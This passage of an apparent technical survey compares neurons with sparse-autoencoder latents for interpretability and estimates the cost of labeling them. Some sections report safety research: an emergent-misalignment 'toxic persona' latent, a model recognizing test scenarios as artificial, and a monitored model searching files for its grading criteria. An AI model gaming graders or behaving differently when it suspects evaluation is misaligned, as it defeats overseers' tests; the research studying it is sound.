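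Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

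On this view, many neurons that seem to detect several things started by detecting one and expanded from there. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of top examples would make this neuron look arbitrary, but its training history makes it easy to understand. An explainer that reads only excerpts from the finished model would still have to write a label that covers all three.

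The 90% figure depends on judgment, as Cammarata acknowledges, because it changes with how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single thing. For instance, one neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

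Agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also helped a model write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

In a harder test, a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from its description. Putting these predictions back into Qwen repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This is stronger evidence than the 95% result, since even a vague description can do well against random text.

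### Neurons in circuits

A label is more useful if the unit it describes plays a clear part in the model's behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest group of units in Llama 3.1 8B that can make a verb agree with its subject. They replaced the activations of all other units with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

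**faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)**

Circuits of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness, and circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

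Arora and colleagues then used the Transluce descriptions from 2024 to study how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states, but changing the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

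Existing descriptions can also miss what a neuron contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's Transluce description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

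In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses for neurons chosen by their top examples, descriptions and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

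### What a dictionary adds

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, and their results partly support both sides. In 13 open transcoders, they looked for latents whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These latents were a minority of each dictionary, but they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, so a team that labels such a dictionary is often paying for descriptions of neurons.

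Many of the other latents depend on the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the starting point within each pair, and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run. With a million latents, only about 22,000 did, and almost half of those matched a neuron. The layer has 20,480 neuron sides. Widening the dictionary from 32,000 latents to a million only slightly more than doubled the number of latents with a close match.

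If this holds elsewhere, most labels for a very wide transcoder would become useless when someone retrained it. But an unstable latent can still correspond to something real. For each of 1,500 bigrams (pairs of adjacent words), the researchers checked whether the top example for the best-matching unit contained that bigram. It did for 76% of bigrams when the units were transcoder latents, and for almost none when they were neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20%. Someone who needs a detector for a specific phrase may therefore still need a dictionary.

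Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly harder when they came from the full range. They were also harder to interpret in early layers. These comparisons used dense models and mostly English text.

### How far the evidence reaches

The case for neurons depends heavily on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range, and they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Liu and colleagues consider this common and designed their agent, *NeuronScope*, to describe several patterns per neuron. A neuron with one main meaning and several minor ones could fit both accounts, depending on whether the minor ones are counted.

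The sparsity result also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense models, though always more slowly than the parameter count.

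Even for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share is higher than it first appears. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all 512 neurons in the shared expert. That makes 832 of 4,608, or 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

According to the same post, experts' neurons look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two models, sorting tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. This weakens the claim that the neurons themselves are clean, but it matters less for labeling, since a label only has to cover the tokens that reach the neuron. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6 and plans a labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate. The post included a request for criticism from Goodfire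 but had no replies in its first days.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another LessWrong response, is about the texts used to get the results. Interpretability is supposed to help predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, so the author wants tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The author also wants explanations to be more informative than reading the prompt. The author expects at least some of the results to carry over to closed models, but nobody outside the companies that own those models can check.

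Others doubt that neurons are the right units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* reports that neurons and learned latents each fall short on accuracy, stability or both, and proposes different units for Gemma and Llama models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The AlexNet result is weak evidence about current language models, since Cammarata also blames early architectures for messy neurons.

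### What changes in the bill

Using neurons removes the need to train and store dictionaries. The model already computes its neurons' activations, so there are also no encoders to run, which can need several times as much computation as the subject model.

Finding examples would also take less text. If 320 of the 131,072 expert neurons in a Qwen3.6 layer count as strongly active on each token, the average neuron is strongly active once in about 410 tokens, while the average latent in a Gemma 2 dictionary of the same size fires once in about 2,200. Some neurons will be strongly active much less often than average, especially in experts that the router seldom selects.

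Neuron labels might also stay useful for longer than labels for dictionary features. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so one set of labels may partly serve both the base model and its chat version. Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, has separate dictionaries for the base and chat models.

Each unit still needs an explanation and a test, and how much money this step saves when the units are neurons instead of latents depends on the method. Gemma 3 27B has 2.7 million neuron sides, about a twentieth of the 52 million latents in the smaller Gemma Scope 2 total. Labeling each side with a single GPT-4o-mini prompt at $0.0002 would cost about $530, compared with $10,400 for the latents. But if neurons need agents, even the cheaper kind, at $0.0061 per unit, would cost $16,300, more than labeling all the latents with single prompts. For Qwen3.6's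 10.5 million sides, that agent would cost $64,000, and agents at $0.39 to $1.70 per unit would cost between $4 million and $18 million. Separate descriptions of a neuron's inputs, outputs and minor modes would add to these totals.

The labels would also take more work to use. At the 2.9% limit, someone tracing a single token through Gemma 3 27B would have 286,000 active neurons to consider. With one dictionary per layer and 60 active latents in each, they would have about 3,700 latents to consider, though these would probably capture less of what the model does. MLP neurons don't cover the attention heads, which move information between tokens, so a complete account of the model would need other units for those.

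## Labeling only some of the latents

A team that keeps its dictionary doesn't have to label all of it. It can label a random sample, the highest-ranked latents, or each latent when someone asks about it. Each option costs far less than labeling every latent, but they leave different latents unlabeled.

### Random samples

Most quality figures for automated labels come from a few hundred latents, which is usually enough for an average. If a proportion p of the labels in a random sample of m latents are good, the 95% margin of error is about:

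**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ m)**

The margin of error is widest when p is one half, where it is 4.4 percentage points for 500 latents. Halving it takes 2,000 latents. A sample of 500 gives almost the same margin for a dictionary of 34 million latents as for one of 16,384. Explaining and scoring 500 latents with GPT-5.2 would cost about $12, at the $0.0235 per latent that Chen and colleagues give.

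Even a smaller sample can save a team from wasting money. Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in 155 of 200 latents. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the same readers would probably find no pattern in 72% to 83% of the whole dictionary, and most of its labels would be guesses.

Comparisons need larger samples. With 500 latents from each of two dictionaries, the margin of error on the difference is up to 6.2 points. Comparing two explainers takes fewer latents, because both can label the same ones. Separate figures for each layer take many more. Spreading 500 latents over the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B gives only about eight per layer, and a 4.4-point margin for every layer would take 500 per layer, or 31,000 in total.

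A uniform sample also counts every latent equally, however rarely it fires. Someone reading transcripts mostly sees latents that fire often, and the labels on those may be better or worse than the dictionary's average. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire gives an estimate of the quality of the labels that reader sees.

Random sampling is very bad at finding rare things. If r of the n latents in a dictionary are relevant to a question, the chance that a sample of m includes at least one of them is about:

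**chance = 1 − (1 − m ÷ n)^r**

Suppose ten latents in a dictionary of 34 million respond to plans for deceiving a user. Labeling 34,000 random latents would give about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the ten. A 50% chance would require labeling 2.3 million, and a 95% chance of finding all ten would require labeling 99.5% of the dictionary.

Finding no latents of a given kind in a random sample is also weak evidence that the dictionary has none. If none of 500 random latents relates to deception, the true share could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or about 200,000 latents out of 34 million.

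### Ranking latents by how much they changed

To find rare latents that matter, a team can compute some number for every latent and label only those at the top of the list. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million latents for the middle layer of GPT-4o, and they narrowed these down in four steps:

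1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and recorded each latent's average activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased.
3. They artificially strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model, and another model graded the answers for misalignment.
4. They explained the ten latents with the strongest effect, using top examples, the tokens each latent promotes, and OpenAI's o3 as an explainer.

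The most powerful of the ten latents activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" latent made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

Labeling was a tiny part of this work. Explaining ten latents costs a few cents and requires some reading. Testing 1,000 latents on 44 prompts requires at least 44,000 graded answers, and testing the whole dictionary would require over 92 million.

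The ten latents ranked between 10th and 573rd on the list. Only four were in the first 100, so the researchers would have missed the other six if they had stopped there.

Ranking latents by increase in activation also puts those whose activation fell most at the bottom. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the ten latents that did most to restore good behavior when strengthened, out of the 1,000 whose activation had fallen most. Strengthening the latent with the largest fall brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models.

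GPT-5 had labeled that latent "instructional explanatory content" based on web text. But in conversations it fires most strongly at the start of the assistant's reply, and OpenAI concluded that it is tied to the model's normal assistant persona. Someone searching the 2 million latents by label alone would have had no reason to select it.

Developers can apply the same method to ordinary training. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists the ten latents whose activation rose most between the two on each of six sets of prompts. One latent it discusses is number 1,016,802, so the dictionary had more than a million latents.

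On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the lists included latents for suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. This suggested that the model had learned to recognize such scenarios as artificial. In 100 scenarios, the model normally took no misaligned actions. When the researchers suppressed these latents and some related directions, one at a time, the rate of misaligned actions was between 0% and 9%, depending on the direction. Suppressing random latents led to no misaligned actions.

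Most of the listed latents were mundane, such as one for colons after field names in structured data. An automated pipeline produced most of the labels, but people rewrote five of them, including those for all four latents that the researchers studied closely. Rewriting labels by hand is practical for 60 latents but not for a million.

### Ranking by influence on a behavior

The latents that change most don't necessarily cause the behavior, and measuring change requires two versions of a model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead rank latents by their influence within one model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the unwanted behavior and one without. For each answer, they estimate how much less likely it would become if they replaced the latent's contribution to the activations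 with its average value:

**influence = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)**

Here a is the list of activations at one token, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the answer changes as each activation changes. Influence is high when the latent is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. The final ranking uses the difference in influence between the two answers, averaged over tokens and pairs.

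The direct approach, running the model again for every latent, would take at least 140 million runs for 2 million latents and 35 pairs of answers. The estimate needs only one forward and one backward pass per answer, or 70 of each, followed by multiplications that take little compute.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 highest-ranked latents for each of two behaviors, emergent misalignment and the model's tendency to validate a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For both behaviors, this set contained more latents that could change the behavior than the top 100 by change in activation did. The same latent ranked first for both. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and its top examples are emotionally charged political arguments.

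The formula assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the latent's contribution changes, so its estimates can be badly wrong for some latents. It also requires examples of the behavior, and a latent that is inactive on the chosen prompts will rank low even if it would cause the same behavior on other prompts.

| Date | Source | Ranking criterion | Latents ranked | Tested by steering | Explained |
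|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Increase after fine-tuning | 2.1 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Increase during post-training | Over 1 million | 4, plus others found separately | Top 10 on each of six prompt sets |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Decrease after fine-tuning | 2 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| December 2025 | Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Influence on a behavior | About 2 million | 100 per behavior | 1 in detail |

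### Starting from a concept or a circuit

A team that has no examples of a worrying behavior can write its own texts about the concept. In April 2026, Anthropic described a system that monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. The researchers began with a list of concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find the matching latents. The researchers then added others they had noticed while reading transcripts.

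The system flagged a training transcript if one of these latents activated in the top 1% of a reference set. A latent for deception also fires when the model merely reads about deception, so a Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones. In one of the remaining transcripts, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the task's grading criteria, which it eventually found.

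This method can find a latent that has no label, but it leaves everything outside the list unmonitored.

The latents in a traced circuit are also candidates for labeling. An attribution graph shows which latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes such graphs among the practical tools for its alignment assessment. A circuit requires far fewer labels than the whole model. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names a state capital, their method selected 257 of 458,752 neurons. But a graph covers only one prompt, and the software prunes weak connections, so a latent that would matter on a slightly different prompt may be missing.

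### Filters and routing

Some latents don't need a language model to explain them. If a latent fires only on one particular token, a program can find that out by counting. Two numbers are enough:

**share of the latent's firings = firings on the token ÷ all firings of the latent**

**share of the token's occurrences = firings on the token ÷ all occurrences of the token**

If both are close to 1, the program can use the token as the label. A similar count by position identifies latents that fire at a fixed place in a text, such as the second token, whatever the token is. The counts come from records the team already has after collecting activations.

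Skipping the explainer saves only about $0.0002 per latent with GPT-4o-mini. The team can save more by also skipping the fuzzing test used for scoring, which costs $0.0068 with Llama 3.1 70B. The test isn't needed because the two shares already measure how well the label predicts the firings.

Both numbers are necessary. One latent in Gemma 3 27B fires only on the slash character, so it passes the first check. But it would fail the second, because it fires on the slash only in "coffee/tea", and the label "slash" would be wrong almost everywhere else.

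The Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR) is designed to sort latents like this one automatically. It takes a latent's top ten examples and cuts them in several ways: the firing token alone, the token before it, the token after it, and windows of three lengths. It also uses the tokens the latent promotes or suppresses. A small embedding model then measures how similar the pieces are to one another, with a penalty if they also resemble the pieces from other latents. AIR sends only the most distinctive kind of evidence to the explainer, with a short, generic prompt.

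On 500 random latents from Gemma 3 27B, the explainer used about a ninth as many tokens with AIR as with a more elaborate prompt from Neuronpedia, and about a sixtieth as many as with the older line-by-line format. AIR's fuzzing scores were slightly higher than the Neuronpedia prompt's. AIR's scores come from the best of nine embedding models, chosen on the same 500 latents, but all nine scored higher than both older prompts. AIR labeled the slash latent "coffee or tea", which scored 0.9, while the same explainer wrote "or" with the Neuronpedia prompt, which scored 0.45.

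AIR can also choose the wrong evidence. For a latent that fires in discussions of big O notation, a way of describing how fast algorithms run, AIR gave the explainer only the letter O. The explainer described the latent as "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty".

A filtered version of AIR skips latents that have no clear pattern or whose effect on the output is clearer than what activates them. Its average score is much higher, but mostly because it leaves out latents that would have scored badly. The filter can still save money. If three-quarters of a dictionary looks incoherent, as in Meng and colleagues' sample, skipping those latents would cut the cost of explaining and scoring by about three-quarters.

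Some skipped latents may have a pattern too abstract for an embedding model to detect, like the latent for conceptual parallelism that an agent eventually explained. A team should therefore keep a list of the latents it skips and investigate a random sample of them.

### Labels on demand

On-demand labeling means labeling a latent only when someone comes across it and wants to know what it does. Neuronpedia works partly this way. It has pages with top examples for many latents, and users can request an explanation through the site or its API.

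*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes how Neuronpedia combined this with attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. A user types a prompt, gets a graph a few seconds later, and can point at a latent to see its label. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. The labels had to be short enough to fit on a crowded diagram, so Neuronpedia wrote a new prompt, the one that AIR later competed with. The new prompt gives the explainer the tokens that follow each peak activation and the tokens that the latent promotes. For a latent that fires just before the number 8, the old method produced "citation numbers" and the new one produced "say 8".

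Neuronpedia ran the new prompt in bulk only on layers 16 to 25 of the model's transcoders. At 16,384 latents per layer, that is about 164,000 of the 426,000 latents, or 38%. Users could request the new kind of label for the others. Lin expected the method to be worse at patterns that extend over longer texts, but had not found an example. The coffee-or-tea latent seems to be a small example, because the explainer focused on the slash and ignored the words around it.

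Speed matters more here than in a bulk run because a researcher is waiting for the labels. A single prompt takes about 7 seconds, which is tolerable. An agent takes between 3 and 20 minutes, so it is better suited to a short list left running overnight. Labeling a graph with 500 unlabeled latents using single prompts to GPT-4o-mini would cost about 10 cents, and the requests could run in parallel.

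The explainer still needs example texts. If the team has no saved excerpts, it can replace the corpus scan with the short token probes that Liu and colleagues built into DAFI. Probing a single latent requires processing about 590,000 token positions, an eighth as many as the corpus scan.

Labeling latents on demand saves little if people want a label for every latent they encounter. With 60 active latents per token, a 10,000-token transcript contains 600,000 activations. Many are repeat activations of the same latents, but they could still cover a large part of a 131,072-latent dictionary.

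Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe this problem in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers at Anthropic typically find a transcript with worrying behavior and then look for the important latents in it. Even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many of the latents are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

To solve this, they propose averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and training an SAE on the averages. Each turn then has one set of active latents instead of one set per token. They trained such an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tried it on a conversation in which the model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent in the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

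Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the turn-level latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they lose detail, and with them the judge identified the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% with ordinary latents. The turn-level latents also form a separate dictionary, which needs its own labels.

### Is full coverage necessary for safety?

People who want to catch dangerous behavior have good reason to distrust partial coverage. The methods above rank latents using a known behavior, a list of concepts or an earlier version of the model, and a problem that nobody has thought of may not appear in any of these. Text search doesn't help either, because a search for "deception" cannot return an unlabeled latent.

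Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew about the misalignment, a grading model could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the important latents were likely to stand out. They don't know whether the method would work as well after longer and broader training.

They tested part of the objection by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. A researcher who knew nothing about the problem would have had a good chance of noticing it by labeling those 100 latents out of 2.1 million. This ranking still requires the model from before fine-tuning, and it doesn't identify which of the 100 latents cause harm.

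Latents found through one problem can also help detect others. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the usual test detected no misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Open-ended comparisons are less reliable. When Anthropic ranked the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on random chat questions, nine of the top ten labels described chat formatting or the form of user requests. The same method gave an unexpected result on questions about the model's opinions, where the latent that fell most was one for an AI reflecting on itself. This suggested that post-training made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself.

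The usual reply to the objection is that most latents are irrelevant to any given question. The evidence for this is strong when the question is specific. For example, ten latents out of 2.1 million were enough to study emergent misalignment, and labels for the rest would have added little. Researchers can also look for a latent without its label by running contrasting texts through the model, or use a natural language autoencoder to describe a suspicious activation directly.

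That reply is much weaker for open-ended monitoring, where nobody knows the question in advance. Labeling every latent would help there, because a language model could read all the labels and pick out the worrying ones. At 20 tokens per label, reading 34 million labels would cost about $100 at GPT-4o-mini's 2024 price. A person reading one label per second without a break would need more than a year.

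Labeling every latent in a dictionary would still leave gaps. Labeling cannot reveal a concept that has no latent, such as the London boroughs missing from Anthropic's largest dictionary. A label can also make an important latent hard to find. For example, a search for "assistant persona" would not have found the latent labeled "instructional explanatory content".

Giving every latent a cheap label makes the dictionary searchable by text, and at about $200 per million latents this is easy to justify if many people will use the dictionary. The more expensive agents make more sense for latents that have already stood out in a ranking or a suspicious transcript.

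## What a whole dictionary costs, and how the total grows with the model

Labeling every latent in a dictionary can cost a few hundred dollars or more than a billion, depending on how many latents it has and how much work goes into each label.

### The bill at four levels of care

Paulo and colleagues give unit prices for explaining and fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B, Choi and colleagues for Transluce's run, and Parkhamchuk and Payne for an agent. The total is the unit price times the number of latents. For a billion latents with fuzzing, for example:

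1,000,000,000 × ($0.0002 + $0.0068) = $7 million

| Level of care | Unit price and date | 1 million | 34 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | $0.0002 (2025) | $200 | $6,800 | $200,000 |
| Explanation and fuzzing | $0.007 (2025) | $7,000 | $240,000 | $7 million |
| Best of 25 attempts, at Transluce's price | $0.046 (October 2024) | $46,000 | $1.6 million | $46 million |
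| Agent | $0.39–1.70 (2026) | $390,000–1.7 million | $13–58 million | $390 million–1.7 billion |

The 34 million column corresponds to the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and the last column to a dictionary wide enough for once-in-a-billion concepts.

Some of these totals are probably inaccurate. An explanation from Llama probably costs nearer $0.0006, which would triple the total in the first row. Transluce's price covers two descriptions per neuron, and a latent needs only one, so $23 million is a better estimate for a billion latents. Only about 12 million of the 34 million Claude latents were working, so labeling that dictionary would cost about a third of the total in the table.

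Token prices have also changed. *E2SIM* (2026), a November paper on simulating people's everyday behavior, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Input that the provider has cached from an earlier request costs a tenth as much. With the 40 excerpts that Paulo and colleagues used, about 400 tokens of instructions and their token counts for fuzzing, the price per latent is:

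writing: 1,680 × $0.0000002 + 30 × $0.0000012 ≈ $0.00037

fuzzing: 19,600 × $0.0000002 + 249 × $0.0000012 ≈ $0.0042

| At November 2026 prices | Per latent | 1 million | 34 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | $0.00037 | $370 | $12,600 | $370,000 |
| Explanation and fuzzing | $0.0046 | $4,600 | $156,000 | $4.6 million |
| The same, with repeated text cached | $0.0020 | $2,000 | $67,000 | $2 million |

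The last row is optimistic, because each fuzzing request is only about 1,000 tokens long and some providers don't cache prompts that short. All three rows are for a model that answers without reasoning first. If it wrote 250 tokens of reasoning in each of the 21 requests per latent, the second row would more than double.

A specialized scorer can be much cheaper. Chen projected the cost of using the decision model Jev to check 425,984 latents, one dictionary of 16,384 for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Detection would cost $32 and simulation $794. For a billion latents, they would cost about $74,000 and $1.9 million. These projections use 640 tokens of test text per latent, a fifth of what 100 excerpts contain. Even at five times the price, to cover all 100 excerpts, detection with Jev would cost about as much as writing the explanations.

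### Years of work

Chen also projected how long the checks would take. Jev answers up to 70 questions per request, so simulating one latent on 640 tokens takes about nine requests. With a median wait of 1.15 seconds and eight requests running at once, the 425,984 latents would take 155.9 hours. For a billion:

155.9 hours × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 425,984 ≈ 366,000 hours ≈ 42 years

The vendor accepts at most 1,200 requests a minute, which limits how much parallel requests can speed up the job. About 23 parallel workers would reach that limit, and the job would still take about 14.5 years. Detection needs far fewer requests and would take 4.6 years with eight workers, or 1.6 years at the limit.

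A team that runs its own scorer has no such limit. Choi and colleagues needed about 116 GPU-hours to score one description for each side of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, or 917,504 descriptions. At the same speed, a billion descriptions would take 126,000 GPU-hours, which is 14 years on one A100, 82 days on the 64 that Transluce used, or about five days on 1,000. At the $1.79 per GPU-hour that Transluce paid in 2024, the rental would cost about $226,000 in every case.

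Those figures depend on efficient software. Chen ran an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator on one H200, a newer and faster GPU, and needed 2 hours and 10 minutes for 11,590 texts. At that rate, a billion latents with ten texts each would take more than 200 years. The GPU was busy only 4.6% of the time because the program processed the probabilities on the computer's main processor. Chen suggests reading the few needed values directly from the model instead.

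Explaining and fuzzing a billion latents takes about 21.6 trillion tokens, nearly all of them input. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 at 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs, or 1.2 billion tokens a day. At that rate, one node would need 49 years if Kimi K2 were both the explainer and the scorer.

| Job for a billion latents | Setup | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with Jev | Eight workers | 42 years |
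| Simulation with Jev | Vendor's rate limit | 14.5 years |
| Simulation with Transluce's scorer | 64 A100s | 82 days |
| Simulation with Transluce's scorer | 1,000 A100s | 5 days |
| Explanation and fuzzing at Kimi K2's speed | One eight-GPU node | 49 years |
| Explanation and fuzzing at Kimi K2's speed | 100 nodes | 6 months |
| Explanation and fuzzing at Kimi K2's speed | 1,000 nodes | 18 days |

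The figures in the last three rows are somewhat too low because Goodfire's speed is for reading text, and the model also has to write a little. The ten nodes Goodfire used would need two months for a dictionary of 34 million latents.

Agents would need far more parallel runs. At 20 minutes per latent, 1,000 agents would take 38 years to process a billion latents. Finishing in two weeks would require a million agents running at once, all with access to the subject model.

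### What a larger model changes

A larger subject model raises the cost of collecting activations and usually the number of latents, but hardly changes the price of one explanation. Comparing Gemma 2 9B with Kimi K2 shows how far apart these effects can be. The labeling costs in this table include fuzzing, at November 2026 prices, with one dictionary per layer:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 | Ratio |
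|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 9 billion | 1 trillion | About 110 |
| Parameters used per token | 9 billion | 32 billion | 3.5 |
| Numbers in the residual stream | 3,584 | 7,168 | 2 |
| Layers | 42 | About 60 | 1.4 |
| Labeling, a million latents per layer in both | $190,000 | $280,000 | 1.4 |
| Labeling, if width doubles with the residual stream | $190,000 | $550,000 | 2.9 |

With dictionaries of the same width, labeling the dictionary of a model with over 100 times as many parameters costs only 1.4 times as much. The last row is probably more realistic, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Even in that row, the cost grows far more slowly than the number of parameters.

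Collection would still cost less than 1% of the $280,000 for labeling. Running Kimi K2 over 400 million tokens would cost about $110 at the 2024 GPU price, and encoding them with a million latents in every layer would add about $1,500. The share would be larger for much rarer latents or much wider dictionaries.

The price per explanation could still rise if a more capable model's latents depend on longer passages. With excerpts of 256 tokens instead of 32, writing an explanation would cost $0.0022 per latent and fuzzing $0.0087, so a billion latents would cost about $11 million instead of $4.6 million. Using a stronger explainer would also raise the price. Writing a billion explanations with GPT-5.2, at about a cent each, would cost nearly $10 million before any scoring.

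Dictionaries that span several layers could reduce the number of labels, but they are harder to train. McDougall and colleagues point out that when latents can write to many layers, the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Computation would grow at the same rate, but software that skips inactive latents keeps it roughly linear. The team trained dictionaries covering every layer at once only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

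### Does training or labeling cost more?

Somebody has to train a dictionary before anyone can label it. Each latent has two lists of weights, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

**training operations = 12 × numbers in the activation list × latents × tokens**

Lieberum and colleagues report that, for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens they used for such a dictionary would take about a day, which agrees with this formula to within a few percent.

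The same training would cost about $180 at the 2024 price on A100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Running Gemma over the text would add nearly $600 if done for this dictionary alone, though Lieberum and colleagues spread that cost over many dictionaries. Writing explanations for all 131,072 latents would cost about $50 at November 2026 prices, and fuzzing would bring that to $600.

Training costs rise faster than labeling costs as a dictionary gets wider, because a wider dictionary also needs more text. The next table applies the formula to activation lists as long as Kimi K2's. The first row uses the 16 billion tokens Lieberum and colleagues chose for their million-latent dictionaries, and the second uses the 40 billion Gao and colleagues used for 16 million latents on GPT-4. The other rows assume that the tokens needed keep growing as n^0.65 for n latents, the trend Gao and colleagues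 measured.

| Latents | Training tokens | Training cost | Explanation and fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 billion | $5,500 | $4,600 |
| 16 million | 40 billion | $220,000 | $73,000 |
| 34 million | 65 billion | $760,000 | $156,000 |
| 1 billion, in one dictionary | 590 billion | $200 million | $4.6 million |
| 1 billion, in 180 dictionaries | 20 billion | $7 million | $4.6 million |

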